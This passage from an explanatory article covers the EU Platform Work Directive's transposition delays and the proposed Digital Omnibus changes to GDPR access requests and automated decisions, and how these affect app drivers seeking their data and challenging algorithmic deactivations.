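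A company has to consult the representatives, but it doesn't need their agreement. The right also covers only representatives of people who legally count as workers, so drivers who are genuinely self-employed, or not yet recognised as employees, get the rules on transparency and human review but not consultation. Whether they can gain that right still depends on the old argument about employment status, although the presumption makes it easier to win.

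A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, reported by the organisation's Simet and Bacciarelli, suggests how much the rule on human decisions could matter. Nearly a third of respondents said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, and Texas is outside the EU, but even a much lower error rate would affect many European drivers.

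Most drivers can't use the EU Platform Work Directive yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia complied with parts of the directive. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had asked the federal government for one in September. France's labour minister had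 said the country would be late.

Delay matters because an EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a state puts it into national law. A courier in Berlin can't yet hold her platform to the new rules, but she can already send it a GDPR access request. The European Commission can take late states to court, and the court can fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a whistleblower directive. Unions also fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken workers' existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

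### The Digital Omnibus and the purpose of a request

The directive adds collective rights, but the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, could narrow the individual right that drivers have been exercising together. The package would amend EU digital laws, including the GDPR. The Commission says it wants to simplify the rules without lowering protection.

An organisation may currently refuse, or charge for, a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission would extend this to cases where a person abuses GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted by Mondaq. Organisations would also find it easier to justify a refusal, because they would need only reasonable grounds for believing that a request is excessive.

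The new wording can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a company can refuse a request only if the person does something abusive as well as having a purpose other than data protection. The Commission's examples support this reading, such as someone who provokes a refusal in order to demand compensation, or who offers to withdraw a request in return for money. On the second reading, having another purpose is itself abuse. A company could then refuse a driver who asks for her trip records to claim unpaid wages, and almost everyone who sends a request through Worker Info Exchange.

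Such a reading would reverse what courts have decided. The Amsterdam judges held in 2021 that pursuing employment and litigation aims was not an abuse. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chambers of labour, warns that the change would let people use the right only for data protection purposes. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that it would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling. In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention, not on the purpose of the request, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.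 They pointed out that the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. Their version would stop people from using requests for extortion without restricting drivers, and it would place little burden on honest companies.

The proposal would also change the rules on automated decisions. A company may already let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. EDRi thinks automation could then become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human review as a formality. Uber could argue that it needs software to block drivers because it has so many of them. A blocked driver would keep the right to have a human review the decision, but she might have lost a week's income by then. In countries that have transposed the Platform Work Directive,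 she should still be protected because the directive requires a person to decide on suspensions.

Neither change is law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them for their effect on privacy. Parliament, the member states and the Commission then have to agree on one text, so the limit on access requests could change or disappear.

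The British drivers who began the litigation don't benefit from the directive, because it covers only platform work done in the EU. But the EU's GDPR still applies to their data as long as a company in Amsterdam controls it, so any limit on access requests would also apply to their requests.
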